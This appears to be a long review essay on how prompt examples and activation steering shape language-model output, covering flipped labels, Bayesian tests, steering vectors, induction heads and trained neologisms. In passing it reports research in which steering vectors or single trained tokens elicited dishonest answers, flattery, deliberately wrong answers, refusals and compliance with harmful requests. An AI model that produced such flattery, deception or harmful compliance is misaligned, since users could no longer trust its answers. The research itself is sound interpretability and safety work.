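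Large models can use the pairs, but this may not fully count as learning. A model that already distinguishes good reviews from bad ones only has to work out which kind is labeled 0. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be mapping the new labels back onto concepts from training, which would be an advanced form of task recognition. The results were also weaker for a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities to recognize a task and to learn one compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

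Flipped labels are a harder test, because the model has to act against what the words mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei, Lu and colleagues gave models 16 examples per class and flipped a growing share of the labels. Small models' answers changed little. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy to 22.5% when all the labels were flipped, so it followed the reversed rule most of the time. The largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models also usually did significantly worse with flipped labels, provided that they could do the task in the first place.

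Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models less likely to follow flipped labels but better at learning arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar". With flipped labels, the original models' accuracy fell to as low as 31%, while the tuned versions never went below chance. With arbitrary labels, tuning improved the smallest model by 9.6 points. Wei and colleagues infer that tuning strengthens a model's reliance on the meaning of labels more than its ability to learn new ones. This can't be true of every kind of tuning, since text-davinci-002, which followed the flipped labels so well, belongs to OpenAI's instruction-tuned family.

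Bayes' rule shows why flipped labels are a stronger test of the inference account than random ones. Assume, for illustration, that 90% of the labels are correct in an ordinary list of reviews and 10% in a deliberately reversed list, and that reversed lists are a million times rarer. Each wrong label then multiplies the odds of a reversed list by 9, and each correct label divides them by 9. If random labelling gives eight correct and eight wrong labels, they cancel out, so a model that follows Bayes' rule should keep labelling reviews correctly, much as Min and colleagues found. But seven wrong labels in a row multiply the odds by 4.8 million, enough to make a reversed list more likely than an ordinary one.

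Thirty-two wrong labels are overwhelming evidence that the list is reversed. A small model that still answers correctly either isn't weighing the evidence this way or has no concept of a reversed list. The large models that gave "wrong" answers behaved more as the inference account predicts.

The models in these experiments all date from 2023 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. A reasoning model could write in its working that the labels look reversed, then infer which rule the user wants. The percentages above don't measure how often that happens or how much such a model gains from examples.

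### The order of the examples

Examples with correct labels can also fail if they come in the wrong order. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, rearranged the same few examples and found that some orders gave nearly the best known results while others were no better than random guessing. This happened in models of all sizes and didn't depend on a particular set of examples. An order that worked well for one model didn't necessarily work for another.

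In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao and colleagues (2021) identified three biases behind such instability. GPT-3 tended to repeat the label that appeared most often in the prompt and labels near the end. It also preferred words that are common in general, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia". Their remedy, contextual calibration, adjusts the probabilities of the possible labels to compensate.

The bias toward recent labels is hard to explain with the inference account. In a shuffled list of reviews, the last label doesn't help predict the next one, so its influence looks more like simple association.

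A preference for frequent labels might also explain part of the 80-point drop on hate speech. If most texts in a dataset are harmless, flipping the labels means that most examples in the prompt are labeled "hate". A model that just repeats the most frequent label will then get most of the test wrong without having learned a reversed rule. In line with this, Yoo and colleagues found that calibration made models less sensitive to wrong labels.

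*Order Matters* (2025) compares the effect of ordering examples with the effect of choosing them. It again found that order was important and that universally good orders were hard to identify. It attributes the instability in GPT-3 to early examples, whereas Zhao and colleagues themselves attributed it to late ones.

### Task location in an artificial language

The proof by Xie and colleagues, in which a model infers the hidden concept behind its prompt, is the formal version of task location. One of their prompts lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". No ordinary biography jumps from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name. In symbols, the proof's condition that the examples must outweigh such breaks is

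$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the concept that the examples share, $\theta$ is any rival concept, and $k$ is the number of tokens in each example. $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is how much higher the log probability of token $j$ is, on average, under the shared concept than under the rival. The right-hand side is the error from the unnatural start of each example and the break before it.

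Suppose that each example provides 2 units of evidence and the error is 1.5. The shared concept then gains at least 0.5 units per example, so after ten examples its odds relative to the rival have grown by a factor of at least $e^{5}$, or about 148. If each example provided only 1 unit, the proof would guarantee nothing, however many examples the prompt contained.

The sum covers every token in the example, so both the review and its label count as evidence. This may explain why a prompt with random labels can still identify the task, but it isn't a proof, because the theorem assumes that the labels come from the shared concept.

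To test the theory, Xie and colleagues created GINC, a set of 1,000 artificial documents totaling about 10 million tokens. They generated each document from one of five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between unseen states and emits a token at each step. The concept determined which moves were likely. The vocabulary had only 50 to 150 tokens, none of them a real word. They then trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on these documents and gave the models prompts with up to 64 examples.

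Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when all the documents came from one concept or when the transitions between tokens were random, so it needed a mixture of coherent documents.

The networks also reproduced several peculiarities of GPT-3. Larger transformers were more accurate, scoring 60%, 81% and 85% with 4, 12 and 16 layers on the smallest vocabulary, even though the two larger ones predicted ordinary GINC text equally well. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unnatural layout interferes at first. They also tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points within a set.

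Order effects don't refute the inference account by themselves. The order of independent examples should not matter, but it makes sense for a network trained on documents to be sensitive to order, because each sentence in a document depends on the one before. Some of the variation may also just be due to a poorly fitted network, since the order test used the 4-layer transformer with the smallest vocabulary, the least accurate combination in the size comparison.

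The networks couldn't learn a concept from examples in the prompt if it was missing from their training documents. In GINC, they only locate a task they already know, whereas the large models that learned to use "foo" and "bar" as labels could at least attach new labels to what they knew.

### Testing the Bayesian account on real models

A network that gets better with more examples isn't necessarily applying Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a stricter test. Suppose a model sees 50 flips of a biased coin and gives heads a 40% chance on the next flip. The researchers then let it write 25 more flips before they ask again. Those flips are the model's own invention and contain no new information about the coin. Over many such runs, the average prediction should therefore still be 40%. In symbols, for any number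 of steps $k$,

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})$$

where $Z_{1:n}$ are the $n$ flips in the prompt. This is called the martingale property, and Bayesian inference must have it whenever the order of the data carries no information.

Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most models passed the coin-flip test when they wrote 25 further flips, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent when the models wrote 100 flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test with numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written in words, about patients who did or didn't have a symptom and a disease.

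GPT-3 did better on the coin flips than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be responsible. They also found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 gained certainty more slowly than a Bayesian would as they were shown more flips, and that GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few.

They conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. But the tests rule out only Bayesian inference that treats the order of the flips as irrelevant. A model trained on web pages might reasonably assign some probability to a string of heads and tails containing streaks, alternating or turning into something else, and a mixture over texts like that needn't have the martingale property. The data were also deliberately small and artificial. The failure would still matter a great deal to anyone who used a model to fill in data for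 missing patients in a drug trial, where order is irrelevant.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) argue that the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They trained small transformers from scratch on three artificial problems. In one, the network sees coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. It can act as a memorising predictor, which assumes the urn is one of those from training and works out which one. Or it can act as a generalising predictor, which assumes the urn could have any mixture of colours and relies on the balls it has seen.

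Suppose that training used only two urns, one with 30% red balls and one with 70%, and the network is then given ten red balls in a row. The memorising predictor assigns almost all of its probability to the 70% urn, so it predicts red for the next ball with probability 0.70. The generalising predictor, if it starts by treating all mixtures as equally likely, predicts red with probability 11/12, or about 0.92.

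Networks trained on many different tasks behaved like the generalising predictor. With a moderate number of tasks, they generalised early in training and memorised later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Memorising fits the training data better, but it's more complicated because the network has to store every urn. Their formula weights the two predictors by this trade-off. With three fitted numbers, it closely matched the networks' predictions, including for combinations of number of tasks and training time that they hadn't used for fitting. On another problem, which involved fitting a line, it explained 97% of the variation.

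This doesn't contradict Falck and colleagues. Wurgaft's networks were trained only on the kind of sequences used in the test, while GPT-4 had to handle coin flips as one of many kinds of text. It also doesn't show that large language models combine the same two predictors. Wider networks memorised more in these experiments, whereas larger language models were better at following new labels, perhaps because their training covers far more tasks than a model could memorise individually.

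A single network can both recognise old tasks and adapt to new ones, in proportions that depend on its training. When Curie translated French, ten examples raised its score by only a tenth of a point, because a prompt with two language names and two colons was already enough for it to use its full translation ability. A model could not have learned from any signifier that "foo" means a good review, so anything it scored above chance on that task came from the example pairs in the prompt.

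## What carries the effect inside the network

A word in a prompt can affect the output only through the numbers the network computes from it. A transformer computes these numbers in stages called layers. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI base model from 2019, has 48 layers. Every token has an activation at each layer, which in GPT-2-XL is a list of 1,600 numbers. Each layer adds its results to that list. Researchers can record these lists, alter them partway through the computation, and see how the text changes.

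### Adding "Love" and subtracting "Hate"

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that their method, Activation Addition, can do this with only two short prompts and no training.

1. Run "Love" through the model and record the activations that enter one chosen layer.
2. Do the same with "Hate", padding the shorter prompt if the two differ in length.
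3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. The difference is the steering vector $v$.
4. Run the prompt that the model should continue. At the chosen layer, replace the activations $h$ at the start of the prompt with

$$h' = h + a\,v$$

where $a$ sets the strength, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

In one example, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." With the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

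The subtraction cancels what the two prompts share, such as being one word at the start of a text, and keeps how they differ. The vector is added only at the start of the prompt. It affects the new tokens because attention carries information forward from those early positions, so it works much like a cue in the first few words, except that a reader of the prompt can't see it.

The layer where a vector is added determines how much of the network can process it. Turner and colleagues tested this with a wedding vector, made by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". They counted the completions that contained words such as "bride" or "honeymoon", which was about 2% without the vector. Adding the vector had an effect even at the first layer, where it is little more than the difference between two entries in the model's vocabulary. The effect peaked at layer 6,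 with over 90% of completions containing such words, and then declined. Turner and colleagues say that the middle layers work best, but layer 6 is quite early in a 48-layer network.

The effect of the scale is easiest to calculate at the last layer, for a vector added to the token from which the model predicts the next one. There, the model scores each candidate token $y$ by multiplying the activation $h$ by a list of numbers $u_y$ that belongs to that token, entry by entry, and adding up the products. Adding $a\,v$ multiplies the odds of "beautiful" over "disgusting" by

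$$\exp\!\big(a\; v\cdot(u_{\text{beautiful}}-u_{\text{disgusting}})\big)$$

Suppose that $v\cdot(u_{\text{beautiful}}-u_{\text{disgusting}})$ is 0.5. A scale of 1 then multiplies the odds of "beautiful" over "disgusting" by 1.6, a scale of 4 by 7.4 and a scale of 10 by 148. But the vector also changes the score of every other token, including tokens that would be ungrammatical. At a high enough scale, these changes outweigh the prompt's contribution, and the text stops making sense. If the vector is added in an earlier layer, this calculation is only a rough guide, because later layers transform the vector.

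### How large the effect was

Steering worked unusually well for weddings. For a range of other topics, steering with a one-token vector at a scale of 2 raised the share of completions about the topic by 5 to 20 percentage points, but it failed for "art".

Turner and colleagues' sampling method may also exaggerate the wedding result. At each step, they drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 30% of the probability. As with a low temperature, a moderate shift in the probabilities can then change nearly all of the output. The researchers also report trying contrasting pairs until they found ones that worked, and showing the best of three completions for each.

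The basic effect also appears in a measurement that doesn't depend on sampling. Adding the wedding vector made GPT-2-XL better at predicting sentences about weddings on web pages, and it predicted other sentences about as well as before. The tokens whose probability rose most were mainly about weddings. The vector barely changed the model's answers to general-knowledge questions.

The researchers had two newer models continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. The table shows how often the models succeeded. Disfluency is the continuation's perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts the text, so lower is better.

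| Model and direction | Success without steering (%) | Success with steering (%) | Disfluency without | Disfluency with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, negative to positive | 44.5 | 56.4 | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, negative to positive | 41.7 | 66.9 | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| OPT, positive to negative | 17.5 | 43.2 | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, positive to negative | 13.8 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Steering helped in all four cases, but it made the text 1.5 to 2.7 times as hard to predict and less relevant to the review. The paper claims the best result to date for turning negative reviews positive, but that result is for Llama 3. With OPT, an older method called PREADD succeeded more often than steering in both directions (62.4% and 63.1%), although its text was much less fluent.

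Turner and colleagues also report that steering worked better than prompting. OPT scored 36.5% with a prompt for positive sentiment, worse than with no prompt. OPT is a base model, so this is weak evidence of how steering compares with a well-chosen word in a current model's prompt.

### Directions for 512 concepts

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reduced the noise by averaging over hundreds of contrasting pairs. It also added the vector at every token after the prompt.

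Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, replaced the subtraction with a trained predictor. At each layer, a small program learns to tell activations where a concept is present from activations where it isn't, using as few as 64 labelled prompts. The researchers then look for the direction to which the program's prediction is most sensitive. If $f(x)$ is the prediction for an activation $x$, they compute

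$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ is the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the prediction fastest. $M$ combines the gradients for all $n$ activations, and the steering vector is its leading eigenvector, the direction along which changes affect the prediction most on average. The researchers used such vectors to make Llama 3.1 8B write Shakespearean English, and they added two vectors together to get dishonest answers in the same style.

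In February 2026, the same four researchers published a study in *Science* that applied the method to 512 concepts. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the concepts fell into five classes: fears (such as of marriage or buttons), experts, moods, fondness for a place, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. When the researchers added the "conspiracy theorist" vector to a model, it explained Apollo 17's photograph of the whole Earth as a conspiracy theorist would.

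The researchers use prompts to find these vectors. They ask the model's opinion of general statements such as "Life is what you make of it," and put an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" before half of the questions. The vector captures what distinguishes the model's activations with the instruction from those without it. Radhakrishnan, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't. This may be true of behaviour that a model has learned to refuse, but the vector for fear of marriage itself comes from a one-sentence prompt.

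How many of the 512 concepts a model can express this way depends heavily on technical details, such as which token's activation the vector comes from. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) examined this choice in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. In Llama 3.1, every test prompt ends with the same few formatting tokens, which label what follows as the assistant's reply. One marker opens the label and another closes it. The table gives the percentage of concepts that the researchers could steer when they took activations from the opening marker, the closing marker, or a token chosen separately for each layer.

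| Class of concept | Marker that opens the label | Marker that closes the label | Token chosen for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 10.3 | 72.7 |
| Fondness for a place | 76.7 | 20.0 | 77.9 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Experts | 36.3 | 54.7 | 78.6 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Average | 61.3 | 49.3 | 78.2 |

The original study took its vectors from the closing marker, which was the wrong token, so the results in that column wrongly suggest that Llama 3.1 barely represents fears. The last column uses the token that attends most to the inserted instruction. Also changing the training labels and the choice of layers raised the success rate to about 95%.

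Failing to steer a model toward a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks that concept. Success rates also depend on what counts as success. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured whether a vector raised the probability of particular target tokens in Pythia, a family of open base models. By that standard, 5 of 23 concepts were steerable in a model with 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 in one with 6.9 billion.

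### Steering from one word to another

Most of these vectors stand for moods, topics or characters. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) built vectors for single words, which are closer to the cues in a prompt. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", they gave the model lists of clues, such as "money, finance, teller, account" for "bank" and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for "treasury". The vector is the average difference between the activations for such lists. Neither list contains the word it points to, so the vector has to come from the meaning of the clues.

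One experiment tested vectors for 15 target words on unfinished sentences, and GPT-4o rated each completion 0 (no shift towards the target word), 1 (a partial shift) or 2 (a clear shift). In Llama 3.1 8B, completions averaged 1.28 when the sentence already suggested the target word and 0.66 when it suggested the other word. The average was 0.18 for unrelated sentences, such as one about booking a vaccine appointment.

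The wedding vector, by contrast, brought up weddings in all sorts of contexts. The difference probably comes from what the researchers subtracted. "Weddings" minus a blank space keeps nearly everything about weddings, while "bank" minus "treasury" cancels the subject of finance and keeps only the difference between the two institutions. The low score of the "bank" minus "treasury" vector on unrelated sentences therefore doesn't mean that "bank" would affect unrelated sentences less than "weddings" would.

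Wang and colleagues also tried a vector made from the words' input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words before any layer processes them. This vector scored only 0.43 on sentences that already suggested the target, and it damaged fluency far more. They conclude that steering needs the representation the network builds from context, but they added the embedding vector at layer 11, which doesn't normally receive raw embeddings. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector worked when they added it at the first layer, which takes embeddings as its input. A word's embedding may therefore carry much of the word's effect, as long as the later layers can process it.

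### Heads that copy

A steering vector is an outside intervention. Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that carry information from the prompt to the output during normal operation. Attention runs in many parallel units called heads, each with its own weights, and some heads have a recognisable function.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Mr Frost" and later reaches "Mr" again. A head in an early layer has already recorded, in the activation for "Frost", that the previous token was "Mr". At the second "Mr", an induction head in a later layer attends mostly to the position with that record and raises the probability of the token there, "Frost". The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, even nonsense. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence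 that induction heads help small models use earlier text. For large models, their evidence was mostly that the heads form at about the same time in training as this ability improves.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second type of induction head, which they call concept induction heads. These copy whole words, even those made up of several tokens, and pass on something closer to a word's meaning than to its spelling. They are responsible for tasks such as translating single words. When the researchers disabled the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. The routes for copying exact wording and meaning therefore seem to operate independently.

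Both routes could contribute to the effects in earlier experiments. Copying could explain the "tangerine orange" candles in Smilga's experiment, for example, and translation-like copying could help a Hebrew cue influence English text. Neither route alone explains how koalas lead to eucalyptus leaves, because copying a concept only reproduces that concept. The model must also have stored what koalas eat.

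Induction heads are the part of a network that most closely matches the association account. When a token recurs in the text, their basic mechanism raises the probability of whatever followed it last time, whether or not that is relevant. Other heads can outweigh them, so a network with induction heads doesn't necessarily repeat itself.

### Vectors that carry a task

Heads can also pass on which task the prompt calls for. In 2023, Eric Todd and colleagues gave models few-shot prompts for simple tasks, such as naming a word's opposite. They averaged the outputs of a small set of heads over many such prompts and summed the averages into a "function vector". When they added this vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, the model began to give opposites. In the same year, Roee Hendel and colleagues took a single activation from the end of a few-shot prompt and inserted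 it into a run without examples. The model then performed the task nearly as well as it did with the examples.

This fits the idea that examples help a model locate a task it already knows, since a single vector held everything the model needed from the examples and they could then be removed. But a model that had learned a new rule from its prompt would also have to store it somewhere, perhaps in the same kind of vector. Function vectors therefore show where the result is stored, but not whether the model learned the task from the prompt or already knew it.

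Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared the two mechanisms in 2025 by disabling either the induction heads or the heads that produce function vectors. Disabling the function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had worked as induction heads earlier in training. Copying may therefore be a step towards recognising tasks, and the association and inference accounts could each describe some of the heads in the same network.

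### A rhyme chosen in advance

A word can shape the text that leads up to it, before the model has written that word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model wrote the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

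The researchers found that patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the new line. Although the model writes one token at a time, it had planned possible rhymes instead of starting the line and looking for one at the end. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", even though that no longer rhymed. In each case, the words in the middle of the line changed to lead up to the new ending.

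The planned word acts like a cue that comes from the model rather than the prompt, and it affects every token leading up to the rhyme. This arrangement may be common. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues described word-like representations that many of a model's later computations use.

Suppressing "rabbit" is also a stronger test than adding "Love", because the model had produced the "rabbit" pattern itself while writing the poem, and the line changed when the pattern was removed.

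### Words and vectors on one scale

Bigelow and colleagues, who treat steering as a shift in the starting odds, put words and vectors on a common scale. Their formula for a prompt that contains $N$ examples of some behaviour is, with the symbols adapted to those above,

$$\log(\text{odds of the behaviour}) = k\,a + b + \gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $a$ is the scale of the steering vector, $k$ is how strongly the behaviour responds to it, $b$ is the starting log odds, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence from the examples. Because $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the exponent makes each new example count for less than the one before.

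On this scale, a word that is 1,000 times more common in archaic tales adds $\ln 1000$, or 6.9. A steering vector with $k\,a = 6.9$ would raise the probability of a tale from 0.02 to 0.95, as "hath" did.

The formula predicts sudden switches, and it predicts where they should happen. As an illustration, take $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Without steering, the behaviour becomes more likely than not after 36 examples, because $\sqrt{36}=6$. A vector that adds 2 to the log odds moves that point to 16 examples, and one that subtracts 2 moves it to 64. The same vector can have very different effects on the output:

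| Added by steering | Probability after 1 example | Probability after 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 12% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 27% | 88% |

Someone who tested a vector, or a word, only in the first situation at the lower strength would think it did very little.

In the tests of Llama 3.1 8B playing various characters, the formula's predicted switching points correlated with the actual ones at 0.97. The formula also fitted a task with permuted sentiment labels, which involves no characters.

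The fit held only for moderate strengths, up to a scale of 3 in either direction for some characters and 1.5 for others. Beyond those limits, the probability no longer rose steadily with the scale. Steering generally worked in only one or a few layers. In Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, it sometimes had no clear effect, and the researchers could not tell whether the model represents the concepts differently or the vectors were poor.

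The formula can't establish that steering changes the starting odds while examples act as evidence, because it only adds terms together, and the sum is the same whatever the terms are called. It also doesn't show that examples and vectors work through the same part of the network, since two separate mechanisms that each add to the score for "Yes" would produce the same curve.

One of the paper's results is hard to explain with a single mechanism. Bigelow and colleagues expected vectors computed from prompts with several examples to be at least as effective as vectors computed from a single question, but the multi-example vectors were weaker when both had the same length. The researchers call this counterintuitive and do not explain it.

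### Several concepts in one direction

A vector labelled "happiness" may contain much more than happiness. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a happiness vector that made a model comply with harmful requests, and a vector for awareness of gender bias that increased age bias.

One study measured how much a vector mixes different concepts. It used a medical vector, which is the average activation for answers to biomedical questions minus the average for answers to general instructions. The researchers added this vector to the activations of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as the models answered 128 everyday requests. For each request, another model compared the steered answers with the original and named the most prominent new concept. A vector with a single meaning should add nearly the same concept every time, so the 128 named concepts should be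 similar.

The average cosine similarity between the names was low, ranging from 0.14 to 0.21 depending on the model and layer. In one case, the new concepts included immune signalling, mouse models, scientific studies and the fuel consumption of heavy traffic.

To split the vector into parts, the researchers then paired each activation from a medical answer with the most similar one from a general answer, subtracted the two, and trained a small network to rebuild the differences from 16 basic directions. After they filtered out vague or duplicate directions, two to four remained for each model and layer. One introduced cell signalling, another medical treatments, and another research findings. Their average similarity scores were between 0.33 and 0.46.

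Part of that improvement comes from the filtering, which favours directions with a clear effect. As a check, the researchers filtered randomly chosen differences in the same way, and their own directions still scored higher in most settings. The mixture also depends on the dataset. Biomedical answers differ from general ones in subject, vocabulary and style, so one would expect a broad vector. In a second dataset, of safe and unsafe answers, one of the four combined vectors was narrowly about cyberattacks, and it scored higher than the average of its parts.

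"Love" minus "Hate" is a narrower contrast, but it has the same problem on a smaller scale. Wang and colleagues warn that two sets of prompts often differ in length, grammar or answer format as well as in meaning, and the vector will include those differences too. If a steered text becomes both warmer and shorter, the model may associate warmth with brevity, or the positive prompts may have been shorter than the negative ones.

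### From "can cause" to "does cause"

A steering experiment shows that a direction can produce an effect, but not that an ordinary word produces the effect through that direction. Turner and colleagues claim causality only "in the limited set of contexts examined", and they showed it for the vector, not for the word "love" in someone's prompt.

To make the connection, an experimenter would have to remove from the activations only what the word contributed along the direction, and leave the word in the prompt. Let $h_{\text{cue}}$ be an activation with the word present, $h_{\text{control}}$ the matching activation with a neutral word in its place, and $\hat v$ the steering vector scaled to length 1. The altered activation is

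$$h_{\text{cut}} = h_{\text{cue}} - \big[(h_{\text{cue}}-h_{\text{control}})\cdot\hat v\big]\,\hat v$$

In the miller example, "hath" raised the probability of a solemn tone from 0.065 to 0.765. Suppose an experimenter found a vector for archaic style and made this cut, and the probability fell to 0.59. The vector would then account for 0.175 of the 0.70 increase, or a quarter. The rest would have come through other routes, even if adding the vector at full strength had a large effect on the tone.

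Steering studies often suppress a concept by subtracting a fixed amount of the vector. This is a different test, because it pushes the output the other way whether or not the word's effect came through that direction.

Even removing only the direction being tested can give misleading results. If the network has a second route that takes over when the first is blocked, the direction would seem less important than it normally is. For example, the models that Feucht and colleagues tested paraphrased a text when they could no longer copy it. If the vector mixes several concepts, a large drop in the effect shows that something in the mixture mattered, but not which part.

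The experiments that disabled induction heads and the one that suppressed "rabbit" come closer to this standard than those that only added a vector. But they concern copying, worked examples and rhyme. A word such as "hath" needs to be tested separately, because it may affect vocabulary through one route and plot through another.

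## An invented word, and ordinary words that models read in an unexpected way

Most of the cues so far were words that appeared many times in the models' training data. Researchers can also invent a word that wasn't in that data and train only that word to produce a certain kind of answer. This shows how much a single token can affect the output, and it also led to an odd discovery about the ordinary word "lack".

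### Training one new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. They put the new word in a short instruction after an ordinary question, as in "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer." They paired each question with two answers, one written by a stronger model to show the desired behaviour and one typical of Gemma. Training changed only the new word's embedding.

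The training objective rewards two things. Let $\Delta_c$ be how much training has raised the log probability of the desired answer, and $\Delta_r$ the same for the normal answer. Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c-\Delta_r)\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_c\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. The first term shrinks as the desired answer gains on the normal one. By itself, it would also shrink if both answers became less likely and the normal one lost more. The second term guards against this by rewarding a rise in the desired answer's own probability.

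The researchers trained one word for each of seven behaviours and tested each on 100 new questions. In the table, 0% of the gap closed means that the word had no effect, and 100% means that the model's answers showed the behaviour as strongly as the training answers did.

| Behaviour and measure | No request | Training answers | With the new word | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text (words) | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 1,045.9 | 36% |
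| Short text (words) | 787.1 | 90.1 | 54.0 | 105% |
| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Frequent "like" (% of words) | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 103% |
| Flattery (score, 1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal (score, 1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
| Wrong answer (score, 1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

The average is 92%, and long text is the only clear failure. Even a full paragraph asking for exhaustive detail closed only 39% of that gap, so the limit may lie in how Gemma handles length rather than in what one embedding can hold.

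A new word could also bring in subject matter. After training on answers full of islands, one word scored 1.89 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, fluency and relevance. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.92. (One training answer compares a person who can't get promoted to someone stranded away from "the promotion mainland".)

Since the rest of the network didn't change, Gemma must already have been able to do all of this, and one token was enough to trigger it. On five of the behaviours, ten examples in the prompt closed 46% of the gap on average, while the new words closed about 100%. But these figures are for the best vectors that training can find. An ordinary word's embedding hasn't been tuned to produce a behaviour such as flattery, and it has to work in every sentence where the word occurs.

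The new words also worked less well outside the sentence they were trained in. When Hewitt and colleagues put them into other phrasings, the average fell to 75%, and with two new words in one prompt it fell to 52%. Training on sixteen phrasings raised these figures to 96% and 76%.

### "Give me a lack answer"

The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant. When they requested ten synonyms for the single-sentence word, Gemma falsely replied that it was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "no", "lack", "absence", "void" and six others.

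"Lack" was tested because it seemed a strange synonym for brevity. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to the questions cut the mean length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. When asked for a tiramisu recipe and a lack answer, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and ended with "Repeat."

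Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems unrelated to people but has a similar effect on models. They also tested the synonyms that Gemma gave to differently worded questions about the same new word. Together with "lack", the results are:

| Word in "Give me a ___ answer" | Mean sentences | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| record | 42.8 | 0% |
| citation | 37.1 | 14% |
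| verbatim | 29.3 | 33% |
| declaration | 21.5 | 51% |
| text | 17.7 | 60% |
| lack | 15.8 | 65% |
| assertion | 13.1 | 71% |
| statement | 7.0 | 86% |
| the new word itself | 1.9 | 98% |

"Record" is the most useful word here because it shows that not every noun added to the request shortens the answer. But it serves as a control only by chance, since every word in the table came from Gemma's own lists. Testing nouns picked at random, such as "spoon" or "harbour", would show how unusual "lack" is.

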